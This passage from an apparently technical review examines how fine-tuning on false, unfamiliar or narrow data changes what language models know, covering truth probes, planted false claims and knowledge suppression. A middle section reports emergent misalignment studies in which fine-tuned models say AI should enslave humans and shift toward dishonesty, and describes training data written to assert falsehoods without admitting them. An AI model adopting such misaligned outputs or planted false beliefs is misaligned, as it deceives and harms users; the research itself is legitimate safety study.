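| False claim that mathematical results depend on location | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
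| Conversations with an assistant | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

These scores come from a probe, not from token probabilities. The probe compares a statement's activations with the average difference between the activations of true and false statements. A smaller gap means true and false statements are harder to separate along that direction, but the model may still assign the same probabilities to its answers about them. Retraining the probe after fine-tuning didn't remove the effect, so an outdated probe doesn't explain it.

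The author concludes that false content itself makes truth harder to detect, since the gap fell after training on false documents but not after training on either set of conversations. The results for the mathematics problems weaken this conclusion. Training on these problems, which contained no planted falsehoods, lowered the gap to 0.75, further than training on the false baking instructions did. The author attributes this to the change of subject, but the false documents also differed from ordinary conversation in subject and style.

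The amount of training is another possible cause. The gap fell by 0.10 with 40,000 false documents, 0.15 with 60,000 and 0.21 with 80,000. A better control would use the same number of documents of the same kind but with true claims, as Tian and Rizoiu did for their accuracy tests.

The effect also differed by model size. In the 8-billion-parameter model, nearly all the loss came from lower scores for true statements. In a 3-billion-parameter model, true statements kept scores of 0.92 to 0.96, but the average for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. The conversation and mathematics controls covered only the larger model, so the cause of the change in the smaller one is even less certain.

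### Do extreme beliefs move most?

The same post claims that beliefs with probe scores near 0 or 1 are the least stable. Its author scored statements that should become more likely if the planted claim were true, along with their negations. Low scores tended to rise and high scores tended to fall. The average rank correlation between a statement's original score and the change in that score was −0.67 for the related statements and −0.39 for the negations.

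Regression to the mean can produce such a pattern by itself. The change is the new score minus the old one, so an old score that is high by chance tends to go with a fall. If the scores before and after training have the same spread and a correlation of $r$, the expected correlation between the old score and the change is

$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

The formula gives −0.39 when $r$ is 0.70 and −0.67 when $r$ is 0.10. The published correlations are rank correlations, so the formula applies only approximately, but moderate reshuffling could explain the result for the negations. Reshuffling could explain the stronger result only if the old and new scores were barely correlated.

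Unrelated control statements showed no systematic trend, which counts against regression to the mean as a full explanation. This is weak evidence for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the control scores were mostly stable. Scores that hardly change have an $r$ close to 1, and the formula then predicts almost no correlation. The control scores moved more in the smaller model, so the lack of a trend is better evidence there. The post combines the two sizes, which makes the two cases hard to separate.

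The scale's upper limit also matters, because a related statement that starts at 0.9 has much less room to rise than one that starts at 0.1. Many of the statements, such as one that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, weren't known facts. The result therefore gives little reason to think that a fact the model reliably knows, such as the capital of France, is especially fragile.

### Wrong answers and emergent misalignment

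False training answers can also change behavior unrelated to facts. One example is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task behaves harmfully or deceptively on many subjects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. On a set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

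Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a change should count as emergent misalignment only if it doesn't simply reflect lost capability, and warns that measured rates depend on the judge and its scoring thresholds.

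In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether false answers without harmful content can have the same effect. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. Within each domain, they sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness based on another model's ratings. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, Madrid was a low-level answer, and a claim that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico was at the highest level. Control runs used correct answers.

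The answers in these datasets make different claims but are consistently wrong, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to answer incorrectly in general.

In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest. In all four domains, the less probable the training answers were under the original model, the more misaligned it became. The correlation was stronger than 0.8 on the questions from Betley and colleagues and stronger than 0.7 on a second set. General capability mostly didn't decline. MMLU accuracy fell a little after some of the trivia runs and instruction following fell after some of the cooking runs, but these losses didn't grow with the level of wrongness.

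Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then measured what remained of the model's knowledge, using questions they had kept out of training. Three tests gave different results:

- When the model answered freely, its answers were about as wrong as those in its training data.
- When it chose among the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, its probabilities still favored the true answer.
- A truthfulness probe found it harder to tell true answers from wrong ones of the trained level, and this difficulty grew with the level.

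The model's multiple-choice probabilities suggest that it had mainly learned a new way of answering, although its free answers alone would suggest that it had lost facts that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. The two results may differ partly because fine-tuning used only free answers.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement between these measures internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. The four-domain experiment can't establish this, because the answers least plausible to the model were also the most absurd. A model that had learned to give absurd answers might give strange or harmful answers to other questions, regardless of what it represented as true.

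Their measurements of persona vectors are ambiguous in the same way. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that goes with a trait such as dishonesty. Fine-tuning moved the models toward dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and the shift grew with the level of wrongness. But the original model showed the same trend when it processed the training data before fine-tuning, so the shift may only reflect how false the answers were.

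*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival explanation for how misalignment spreads. Models behaved worse on test prompts whose internal representations lay closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmful behavior averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The explanation resembles the interference between similar examples described earlier, and it doesn't require a conflict between a model's answers and its beliefs. *Knowingly Wrong* doesn't test it.

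### Twelve false facts in two framings

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues came closer to separating belief from falsehood by changing one fact at a time. They started with 20 candidates and kept the 12 for which the original model clearly favored the true version, including Britain's vote to leave the European Union. The other eight were events after the model's training cutoff, so it had no basis for favoring the true version.

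For each fact, the researchers fine-tuned the model on three sets of answers, one true and two based on a false claim. For the instructed version, they told a model to write answers that relied on the claim and never admitted it was false. For the immersive version, they had it write answers from a description of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these prompts before training, so the fine-tuned model saw only ordinary questions and answers.

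A probe scored true and false statements about each fact after training. The surviving belief in the truth is

$$B = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. A positive value means that the true version still scores higher. At zero or below, the false version has caught up or taken its place.

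All the models trained on the instructed answers repeated the false claim, but some kept more of the old belief than others. Those that kept more were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. The 0.96 figure excludes Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than expected from how much of the old belief it kept. With only 12 facts, the 95% interval for the 0.77 correlation is about 0.3 to 0.9.

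The immersive answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. They also pushed most surviving-belief scores below zero, which means the model had largely adopted the false version. In detailed tests on two of the facts, MMLU accuracy stayed within about one point of the original, so the misalignment doesn't seem to come from a general loss of knowledge. However, instruction following was 5 to 8 points lower after the instructed answers than after the true ones.

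The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of belief, because the immersive answers produced less misalignment even at the same level of surviving belief. The two sets of answers differed enough in wording that a simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart 89.3% of the time. The instructed answers also scored higher for sycophancy on all seven facts checked. The instruction to deceive may have left traces in the text, which would fit the suggestion by Betley and colleagues that apparent intent matters.

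The relationship between probe results and misalignment also differed between the two experiments. In the four-domain experiment, misalignment rose as the probe became worse at separating the true answers from the false ones. In the single-fact experiment, misalignment was highest where the probe still ranked the truth well above the falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, but a probe score alone could not have predicted misalignment in both experiments.

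Someone fine-tuning a model can't rely on content filters to catch false facts in the training data. Two filters flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, compared with more than 75% of the answers in datasets of bad medical or financial advice.

### When a false claim spreads

Whether learning a false claim affects a model's other knowledge depends partly on how plausible the claim is and partly on how the training data presents it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible reports of recent events, while others contradicted basic science. The researchers compared fine-tuning on varied documents about each claim with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected weights to store individual statements.

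Plausible false claims spread furthest into related answers when a model was trained on varied documents. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, a model could use the higher temperature in code for a smart oven or factor it into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Most claims also persisted when the model was challenged directly and when it was told to reason from first principles. Training on paraphrases of one description spread the claims less well, and AlphaEdit often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim without making related answers consistent with it.

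Related facts don't all change equally. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that shifts from training on political conversations were weaker on questions further from the training topics. In the probing experiment on Llama 3, claims affected related statements more in the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model, where the scores for those statements rose by 0.05 to 0.27. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they rose by 0.16 for one claim and fell slightly for the other two, even though the score of the false baking claim rose by 0.38.

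The write-up of the probing experiment calls all three of its claims egregiously false, and their implausibility may explain the limited spread. The probe may also partly measure how plausible a statement sounds, since it gave the invented dwarf planet a score of 0.85 before the larger model was trained on any document about it.

Training on a false claim can also weaken the correct answer without replacing it with the false one. When Churina and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, the share of correct answers fell, as it had in English, but the Russian answers more often matched neither the true nor the false version. Checking only for the planted falsehood would have missed part of this damage.

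The memory model described earlier predicts that training on thousands of examples naming Sydney as Australia's capital would also shift the language model's answers to similar questions toward Sydney. These studies didn't test that prediction. Testing it would require comparing the margins of held-out facts after this training with those after a control run whose examples name Canberra.

### When the old belief survives

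A model is most likely to keep its old belief when the false claim contradicts basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and it used the law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. Ordinary truth probes classed most of the other planted claims as true, but were less likely to do so for the most implausible ones.

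When a false claim is plausible, a model trained on it can also still give the old answer to another type of question. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capitals until the models preferred the false city in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons. They then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to find the city that best fitted the answers. That city was the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of cases. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was the true capital in 96.1% of cases, although the model had chosen the false one in 99.6% of direct comparisons.

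The false training still did harm that the direct questions couldn't detect. Accuracy in this game was 3.3 to 26.4 points lower than after truthful training, and many of the extra errors named a third city. The models apparently answered some yes-or-no questions for one capital and some for the other, and the rule then picked a city that was neither.

Restoring the direct answer doesn't always repair this. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5 on data in which false statements replaced all the true ones about some capitals, then retrained it on the true ones. The retrained model preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but found it in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cities. A model that had never seen the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same retraining. When the false statements had appeared alongside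 true ones, accuracy after retraining was 82.7%.

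## What learning unfamiliar true facts does

Even a dataset without errors can damage what a model knows if some of the facts in it are unfamiliar to the model. Several researchers, including John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, had suggested that fine-tuning on new facts might teach a model to make things up, since it rewards answers that the model has no basis for giving. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024, using SliCK to sort facts by how well the model knew them.

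### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

In one study, researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on datasets of equal size with different shares of unfamiliar facts. Each run lasted 50 passes through the data, by which point the model reproduced every training answer. Accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model could reproduce the answers for most of the training facts it already knew but few of the unfamiliar ones.

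At that peak, removing the unfamiliar facts from the training data hardly changed accuracy. After 50 passes, the models trained with those facts did much worse than the models trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unfamiliar facts in the data. Models trained only on known facts lost little accuracy between the peak and the end, so the length of training alone doesn't explain the damage.

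The contrast is greatest when all the training examples come from one SliCK category. The table shows peak accuracy (%) on held-out questions and accuracy after 50 passes over the training data.

| Training facts | HighlyKnown, peak | HighlyKnown, end | MaybeKnown, peak | MaybeKnown, end | All questions, peak | All questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7 | 98.4 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 40.0 |
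| MaybeKnown | 98.4 | 97.5 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 43.6 | 43.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0 | 73.5 | 59.2 | 55.8 | 39.2 | 35.4 |
| Unknown | 95.6 | 55.8 | 52.9 | 36.6 | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| Natural mix | 98.0 | 95.5 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 43.5 | 41.8 |

A model trained only on unfamiliar facts lost almost 40 points on the facts it had known best. One trained only on WeaklyKnown facts, which the original model could produce only when sampling, lost more than 20. There seems to be no sharp line between known and unfamiliar facts. The loss grows as the target becomes less likely under the original model, which is consistent with improbable targets producing larger gradients at the logits. A model trained on the natural mix, about a third of which was unfamiliar, lost only 2.5 points on the best-known facts.

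Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple formula to the accuracy of all the mixed runs after each pass:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the dataset, and the other two numbers count the known and unfamiliar training facts that the model has learned so far. For a dataset split equally between the two, the formula gives 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unfamiliar ones, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. The measured accuracy was 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end. Both predictions are about 2.4 points too low, but the formula predicts the size of the fall almost exactly.

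The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but a model that has learned more unfamiliar facts has also trained for longer, so the formula alone can't show what caused the fall in accuracy. The runs without unfamiliar facts are better evidence of the cause. The formula also covers all test questions, including many whose answers the model never knew, so it understates the damage to facts the model knew well.

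### A second test with smaller models

Gekhman and colleagues tested only PaLM 2-S, so their result might not have held for other models. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in three open models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out known facts rose to 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model learned the question format. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unfamiliar facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. The control run, which had no unfamiliar facts, ended at 95.8%, almost 18 points higher. The other two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points relative to their controls.

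Facts that the model knew less well seem more vulnerable, as the rule linking forgetting to the margin predicts. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. The clean run ended at about 60%, so the unfamiliar facts lowered accuracy by about 17 points, close to the drop of almost 18 points for HighlyKnown facts. But as a share of the clean run's correct answers, the loss was larger for MaybeKnown facts (28%) than for HighlyKnown facts (19%).

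However, fine-tuning on well-known facts alone can suppress WeaklyKnown facts more than fine-tuning on data that includes unfamiliar facts does. The model answered about 16% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly before fine-tuning, 14% after training on the mixture and only 4% to 5% after training on well-known facts alone. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern. After 50 passes, the model trained on HighlyKnown facts answered 8.5% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly, and the one trained on Unknown facts answered 12.2%.

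### Limited capacity, a habit of answering, or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes. New facts might push out old ones once the model's capacity is nearly full. Fine-tuning might instead teach the model to answer questions whether or not it has learned the answers. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

To separate these, they taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions, countries and training settings were the same for both. Although invented, these facts don't contradict anything the model had already learned, so they resemble unfamiliar facts more than falsehoods.

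The model learned every new fact, whether the new places had names that looked like place names or random identifiers. With a million new facts, it lost 39 points on held-out real places when trained with the place-like names, and no more than about 4 with the identifiers. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made little difference. The model still lost 38 to 41 points with the place-like names and 4 with the identifiers.

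Another experiment with 10,000 facts replaced one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the new names and real cities, measured in the model's last layer before fine-tuning.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
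| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's internal representations of real places also moved further when the new names resembled real ones. After the first pass, the representations had shifted by about 5% in both conditions (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity). The shift then stayed at about 5% in the run with identifiers but grew to 11% in the run with name-like places.

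Limited capacity can't explain these results, since a million facts about random identifiers take up as much room as a million about Bergadena and its neighbors. The model was also probably far from full. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts take less than 8 million bits, and the model has 1.5 billion weights. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a model runs out of room.

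The evidence against a habit of answering is weaker. Kaplan and colleagues argue that such a habit should do equal damage in both conditions, because the model saw equally many unknown facts. But "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to distinguish from a city name, and the model might learn to guess only when a question contains an identifier. If habits spread more readily between similar questions, the losses would rise with similarity, as they do under interference. The test therefore rules out a habit that applies to every question, but not one that depends on what the question looks like.

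Gekhman and colleagues favored the habit explanation because accuracy also fell on questions about seven relations they had left out of fine-tuning, such as who founded an organization. In their formula, the penalty for learning unfamiliar facts was 3.0 on these questions, compared with 8.3 on the relations used in fine-tuning. Learning where obscure places are could therefore make a model worse at naming founders. Kaplan and colleagues used only one relation in their invented facts, so their experiment can't show whether interference also affects other relations.

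In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to all the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". Of the test questions the model answered, it got 61.8% right both at the peak and at the end. But it answered only 55.6% of the questions at the end, down from 58.7% at the peak, so correct answers fell from 36.3% to 34.4% of all test questions. When the training data kept the true answers, they fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The "I don't know" labels therefore roughly halved the decline, but the model gave fewer correct answers at both stages.

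A habit of guessing would explain this, because the new labels no longer reward guesses. But interference would also explain it, because a model can learn one shared response to thousands of questions with much smaller changes than it needs to memorize thousands of separate answers.

### Learning to ignore the subject

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) propose a reason why a model might get a question wrong when it knows the answer, which a habit of answering doesn't explain by itself. A model can answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?" from what it knows about Wallock, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". If the model knows little about the people in its training questions, their names don't help it reduce the loss, so it learns to rely on the rest of the question.

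They prove this for a transformer with a single attention layer. In this small model, the logits are a weighted average of those suggested by the subject and those suggested by the question wording, and attention sets the weights, which add up to 1. Let $v_i(w)$ be the logit that part $i$ of the question suggests for answer $w$. When training on the correct answer $a$, the usefulness of that part is

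$$r_i = \sum_w \left(\mathbf{1}[w=a] - p_w\right) v_i(w)$$

A training step raises the attention on the subject if $r_{\text{subject}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{wording}}$, and lowers that attention if $r_{\text{subject}}$ is smaller. All questions about occupations share the same wording, so the change also affects questions about people who weren't in the training data.

To see which facts are harmed, suppose the wording adds 3 to the logit of "actor" and nothing to that of the correct answer. The subject adds nothing to the logit of "actor", but adds 8 to that of the correct answer if the person is famous and 2 if the person is obscure. The table shows the correct answer's margin over "actor" as attention to the subject falls.

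| Attention to the subject | Margin, famous person | Margin, obscure person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The model now gets the obscure person wrong. Its answer for the famous person is still correct, but the margin has nearly halved. The stored information about both people hasn't changed, so in this theory the facts are suppressed rather than erased.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the idea in a real model by fine-tuning Llama-7B on questions whose answers were always the United States, soccer or actor. One training set covered popular subjects and the other covered obscure ones. On questions with other answers, the model trained on popular subjects scored 44.5% and the one trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4%. The second model also attended less to the subject's name. The two models did about equally well on the most popular subjects in the test, but the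 first did better on less popular ones, which is consistent with the calculation.

Every training question of a given type had the same answer, so in both runs a model could answer every question correctly while ignoring its subject. This shortcut works less well on ordinary data, but training on more familiar facts still gave better results there. Llama-7B scored 61.4% after training on the more familiar half of the MMLU history questions and 55.6% after training on the less familiar half. Mistral-7B scored 68.7% and 59.4%, respectively. On two other question sets, training on a random half worked almost as well as training on the popular half, which suggests that some well-known examples are enough to offset much of the harm.

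These results compare two ways of fine-tuning and don't show that fine-tuning made the original model worse. Both fine-tuned Llama models in the test with three answers did better than the untuned model, which scored 20.1% without any solved examples. The "obscure" facts also weren't necessarily unfamiliar in Gekhman and colleagues' sense. In a separate simulation, a small model had seen all the facts in pretraining and could recall every one in its original format. Fine-tuning it on the least popular facts still produced accuracy about 10 points lower than fine-tuning it on the most popular.

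If the theory also holds for large models, training on a million random identifiers should have drawn attention away from real place names too. Kaplan and colleagues found only a small loss, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory. A larger model may be able to ignore identifiers while still attending to names, which a single attention layer with shared question wording can't do.

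### Losing old facts before learning new ones

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. They then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The collapse was larger when there were more new people, and attention played little part in it.

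The researchers mainly tracked the loss on the tokens that state each attribute, so this is one of the few experiments on unfamiliar facts to measure confidence in the correct answer directly. The loss rose close to the level expected from a model that has learned only how common each attribute is. Yet the model still answered correctly about some of the original people, so the damage looked more complete when measured by loss than by accuracy.

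The early collapse may have happened partly because the model was overconfident about people it had never seen. When shown a new name, it gave a high probability to a wrong birthplace or employer. Zucchet and colleagues argue that correcting this overconfidence takes many training steps, and that the old knowledge degrades in the meantime. When they fine-tuned another model on 120,000 people it had already seen but knew poorly, there was no collapse, and accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

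The model's attention patterns remained stable during fine-tuning, so the researchers suspected the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of the facts. A tiny network without attention showed the same rapid loss followed by slow learning. This supports the idea that stored facts interfere with each other, and it seems to contradict Ghosal and colleagues. But the biographies kept the same format in both stages of training, while Ghosal and colleagues used questions in a format their models had to learn. Attention may change more when a model has to learn a new format.

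The timing also differs from the earlier experiments, in which accuracy fell only as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. This may be partly because those experiments measured accuracy, and probabilities can fall before any answers change. Larger models also have more capacity to store facts separately, and at first they gain accuracy from learning the question format, which could hide some early damage.

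### New facts in unrelated answers

A correct answer can lose some of its probability to a word from the new fact. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) call this priming in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. After training on a text that linked joy with the color vermilion, a model also began to use "vermilion" for the color of sand, polluted water and human skin.

They tested 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords for a color, place, job or food. The texts ranged from true statements to strings of shuffled words, so the results aren't limited to true facts. In separate runs, they added each text to 20 to 40 consecutive training batches during ordinary fine-tuning or further pretraining. The priming score is the average, over prompts $x$ on the same theme, of

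$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid x)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid x)}$$

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Priming usually occurred when this probability was below about 0.001, and there was little priming above that. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2 it appeared after only three presentations of a text, one every 20 batches. Priming was much weaker on prompts about other themes, such as questions about jobs after a text about a color.

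The score can exaggerate the practical effect. If a keyword's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001, the score is 100, but the combined probability of all other answers falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point. In the vermilion example, though, the new word replaced some answers that the model had given with high confidence.

Sun and colleagues also showed that the keyword's initial probability affects priming and doesn't merely predict it. They took the 48 texts with the strongest priming and added intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. The priming score fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Llama and Gemma, and PaLM 2 still learned the original text. It is less clear why surprise has this effect. It may be that an improbable word needs a larger change to the weights. That would fit the results for PaLM 2, where priming rose with how well the model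 had memorized the text, but in Llama and Gemma it did not.

### Mixing known and unfamiliar facts

Adding known facts to the training data should help if they offset the harm from unfamiliar ones. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA at rank 1, the lowest possible. They taught the model between 1 and 3,000 unfamiliar facts, adding up to ten known facts for each, and tested it on 21,036 questions. Before training, the model had reliably answered 2,732 of these and refused to answer 3,189. In the table, a fact is lost if the model answered it correctly with every test prompt before training and with none afterward.

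| Unfamiliar facts | Known facts added for each | Questions refused | Well-known facts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 758 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 409 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 709 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 512 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 314 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 425 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 618 |
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 802 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 1,134 |

Training on a single unfamiliar fact eliminated three-quarters of the model's refusals but made it forget only five well-known facts. The model became much more willing to answer without forgetting much, which is evidence against a habit of answering being the main cause of forgetting. The drop in refusals may have had little to do with the fact being unfamiliar, since training on any direct answer could discourage refusals. A run with only known facts would have settled this.

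Adding known facts to the training data often increased the share of facts that the model knew less well than before, but it also increased the amount of training. Adding ten known facts for each of ten unfamiliar ones makes 110 examples instead of 10, and the model went through them all ten times. With 3,000 unfamiliar facts, adding ten known facts for each reduced that share from 0.235 to 0.149. But that model learned only 48% of the new facts, compared with 98% without the known ones, which may be why it forgot less.

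Training on only ten unfamiliar facts caused a different problem. The model gave about half as many distinct answers as before, and it answered "Alençon", the name of a French town, 9,393 times. All ten examples fit into one batch, so training took only about ten updates, at a learning rate 20 times as high as the one Kaplan and colleagues used. The collapse probably came more from unstable training than from the ten facts themselves. Pletenev and colleagues also found that the share of losses in the same subject areas as the training data rose with the number of new facts, reaching about 80% with 500. This is consistent with interference, but 500 facts also cover more subject areas than ten, so the share would have risen even if the losses were random.

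A model is much less likely to start getting a known fact wrong if that fact is in the training data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* followed 43 pairs of gene terms and identifiers, 22 of which were in the training data. At any given stage of training, those 22 had about a 90% lower risk of going wrong for the first time than the other 21 (95% interval: 68% to 97%). The study counted a pair as degraded after a single error, even if the model later got it right again, so some losses may have been temporary. It found no clear link between a pair going wrong and either how often its identifier appeared in medical papers or how often the original model produced it when sampled, but 43 pairs are too few to rule out such links.

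Kaplan and colleagues found the same contrast with thousands of facts. After training on equal numbers of known and unfamiliar facts, their smallest model still correctly answered 99% of the known facts it had trained on, but only 78% of the known facts held out of training. Testing only facts from the training data would have revealed almost none of the damage.

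## Telling lost knowledge from hidden knowledge

When a fine-tuned model is marked wrong on a question it used to answer correctly, the fact may be gone from its weights. The fact may also still be stored, but the model no longer produces it when asked in the usual way. Or the model may still give the right answer, but in a form that the scoring program rejects, such as a paragraph instead of a name. A lost fact has to be taught again, while a better prompt or a more lenient scoring program may be enough in the other two cases.

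### Five tests for a missing answer

The tests below start from facts that the original model knew and the fine-tuned model got wrong.

| Test | What success shows | What success doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again with a few solved examples in the prompt | The model can still produce the fact | That an ordinary question will bring it out |
| Offer a choice of answers | The model prefers the correct answer to the listed alternatives | That it can produce the answer unaided |
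| Read the rank of the correct answer's first token | The answer is still a strong candidate | That the rest of the answer would follow |
| Retrain briefly on other old facts | The tested facts survived, because the retraining didn't teach them | That they would return without retraining |

The remaining test is to read the wrong outputs by hand. This separates wrong names from right answers in the wrong form, but a wrong name doesn't prove that the model has lost the right one.

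Each test can give a false pass. The solved examples must not contain the missing answer, or the model could copy it. With four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If it picks the correct answer for 70% of the missing facts, and guesses whenever it doesn't recognize the answer, it recognizes a share $k$ of them, where $k + (1-k)/4 = 0.7$, so $k$ is 60%. Some facts that failed once will also pass a second test by luck, so an experimenter should put the clean control run's failures through the same tests.

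Failing every test is strong evidence that the model has lost the facts, but not proof. The experimenter can then teach it the missing facts again and count the training steps. If the model needs fewer steps than it does for similar facts it never knew, some trace of the missing facts survived.

### Medical training and trivia questions

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, applied several of these tests to Llama-3.1-8B. They used LoRA to fine-tune it on multiple-choice medical questions, with target answers that gave the correct option and an explanation. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, the share of answers that exactly matched an accepted form fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy on the non-medical multiple-choice questions in MMLU rose from 64.8% to 65.5%.

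TriviaQA and MMLU cover different facts, so the researchers also tested one set of trivia facts as both free-response and multiple-choice questions. Exact matches fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. The first token of the correct answer was the model's top choice almost as often as before, which means much of the damage came later in the answer.

The researchers then examined 300 questions that only the original model had answered correctly. In 232 cases (77.3%), the fine-tuned model's answer had the wrong format or length. One such answer began with the correct token but then added an explanation, as the training answers did. The other 68 included wrong names, refusals and valid answers that the scoring program had rejected. A prompt with four solved examples recovered 270 of the 300 answers (90%), which must include at least 38 of those 68.

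If these failures are typical and few answers changed from wrong to right, problems other than format and length explain only about 5 of the 21 points lost on TriviaQA. But the sample covers one model and one kind of training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, exact matches fell from 30.6% to 1.0%. On multiple-choice tests, its non-medical MMLU score held steady, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.7% to 45.9%. Chen and colleagues developed Recall-Anchored Distillation, covered in a later section, to limit such losses.

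### Recognition survives longer than recall

A model can also score well on multiple-choice questions about facts it has become worse at recalling. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce the answer. When training continued on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more gradually and stayed higher.

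A model needs a weaker memory of a fact to pick it from a few candidates than to answer an open question. If it answers correctly only in the multiple-choice format, its knowledge of the fact may therefore be partly degraded, rather than fully intact but expressed incorrectly.

Davidson and colleagues also trained the models on replacement answers to some of the invented facts. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If a model trained on the consistent falsehood that Sydney is Australia's capital accepts "Canberra", the experimenter should check whether it also accepts "Sydney". The false option has to be plausible, because rejecting "banana" as a capital shows very little.

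### Short training answers make a model terse

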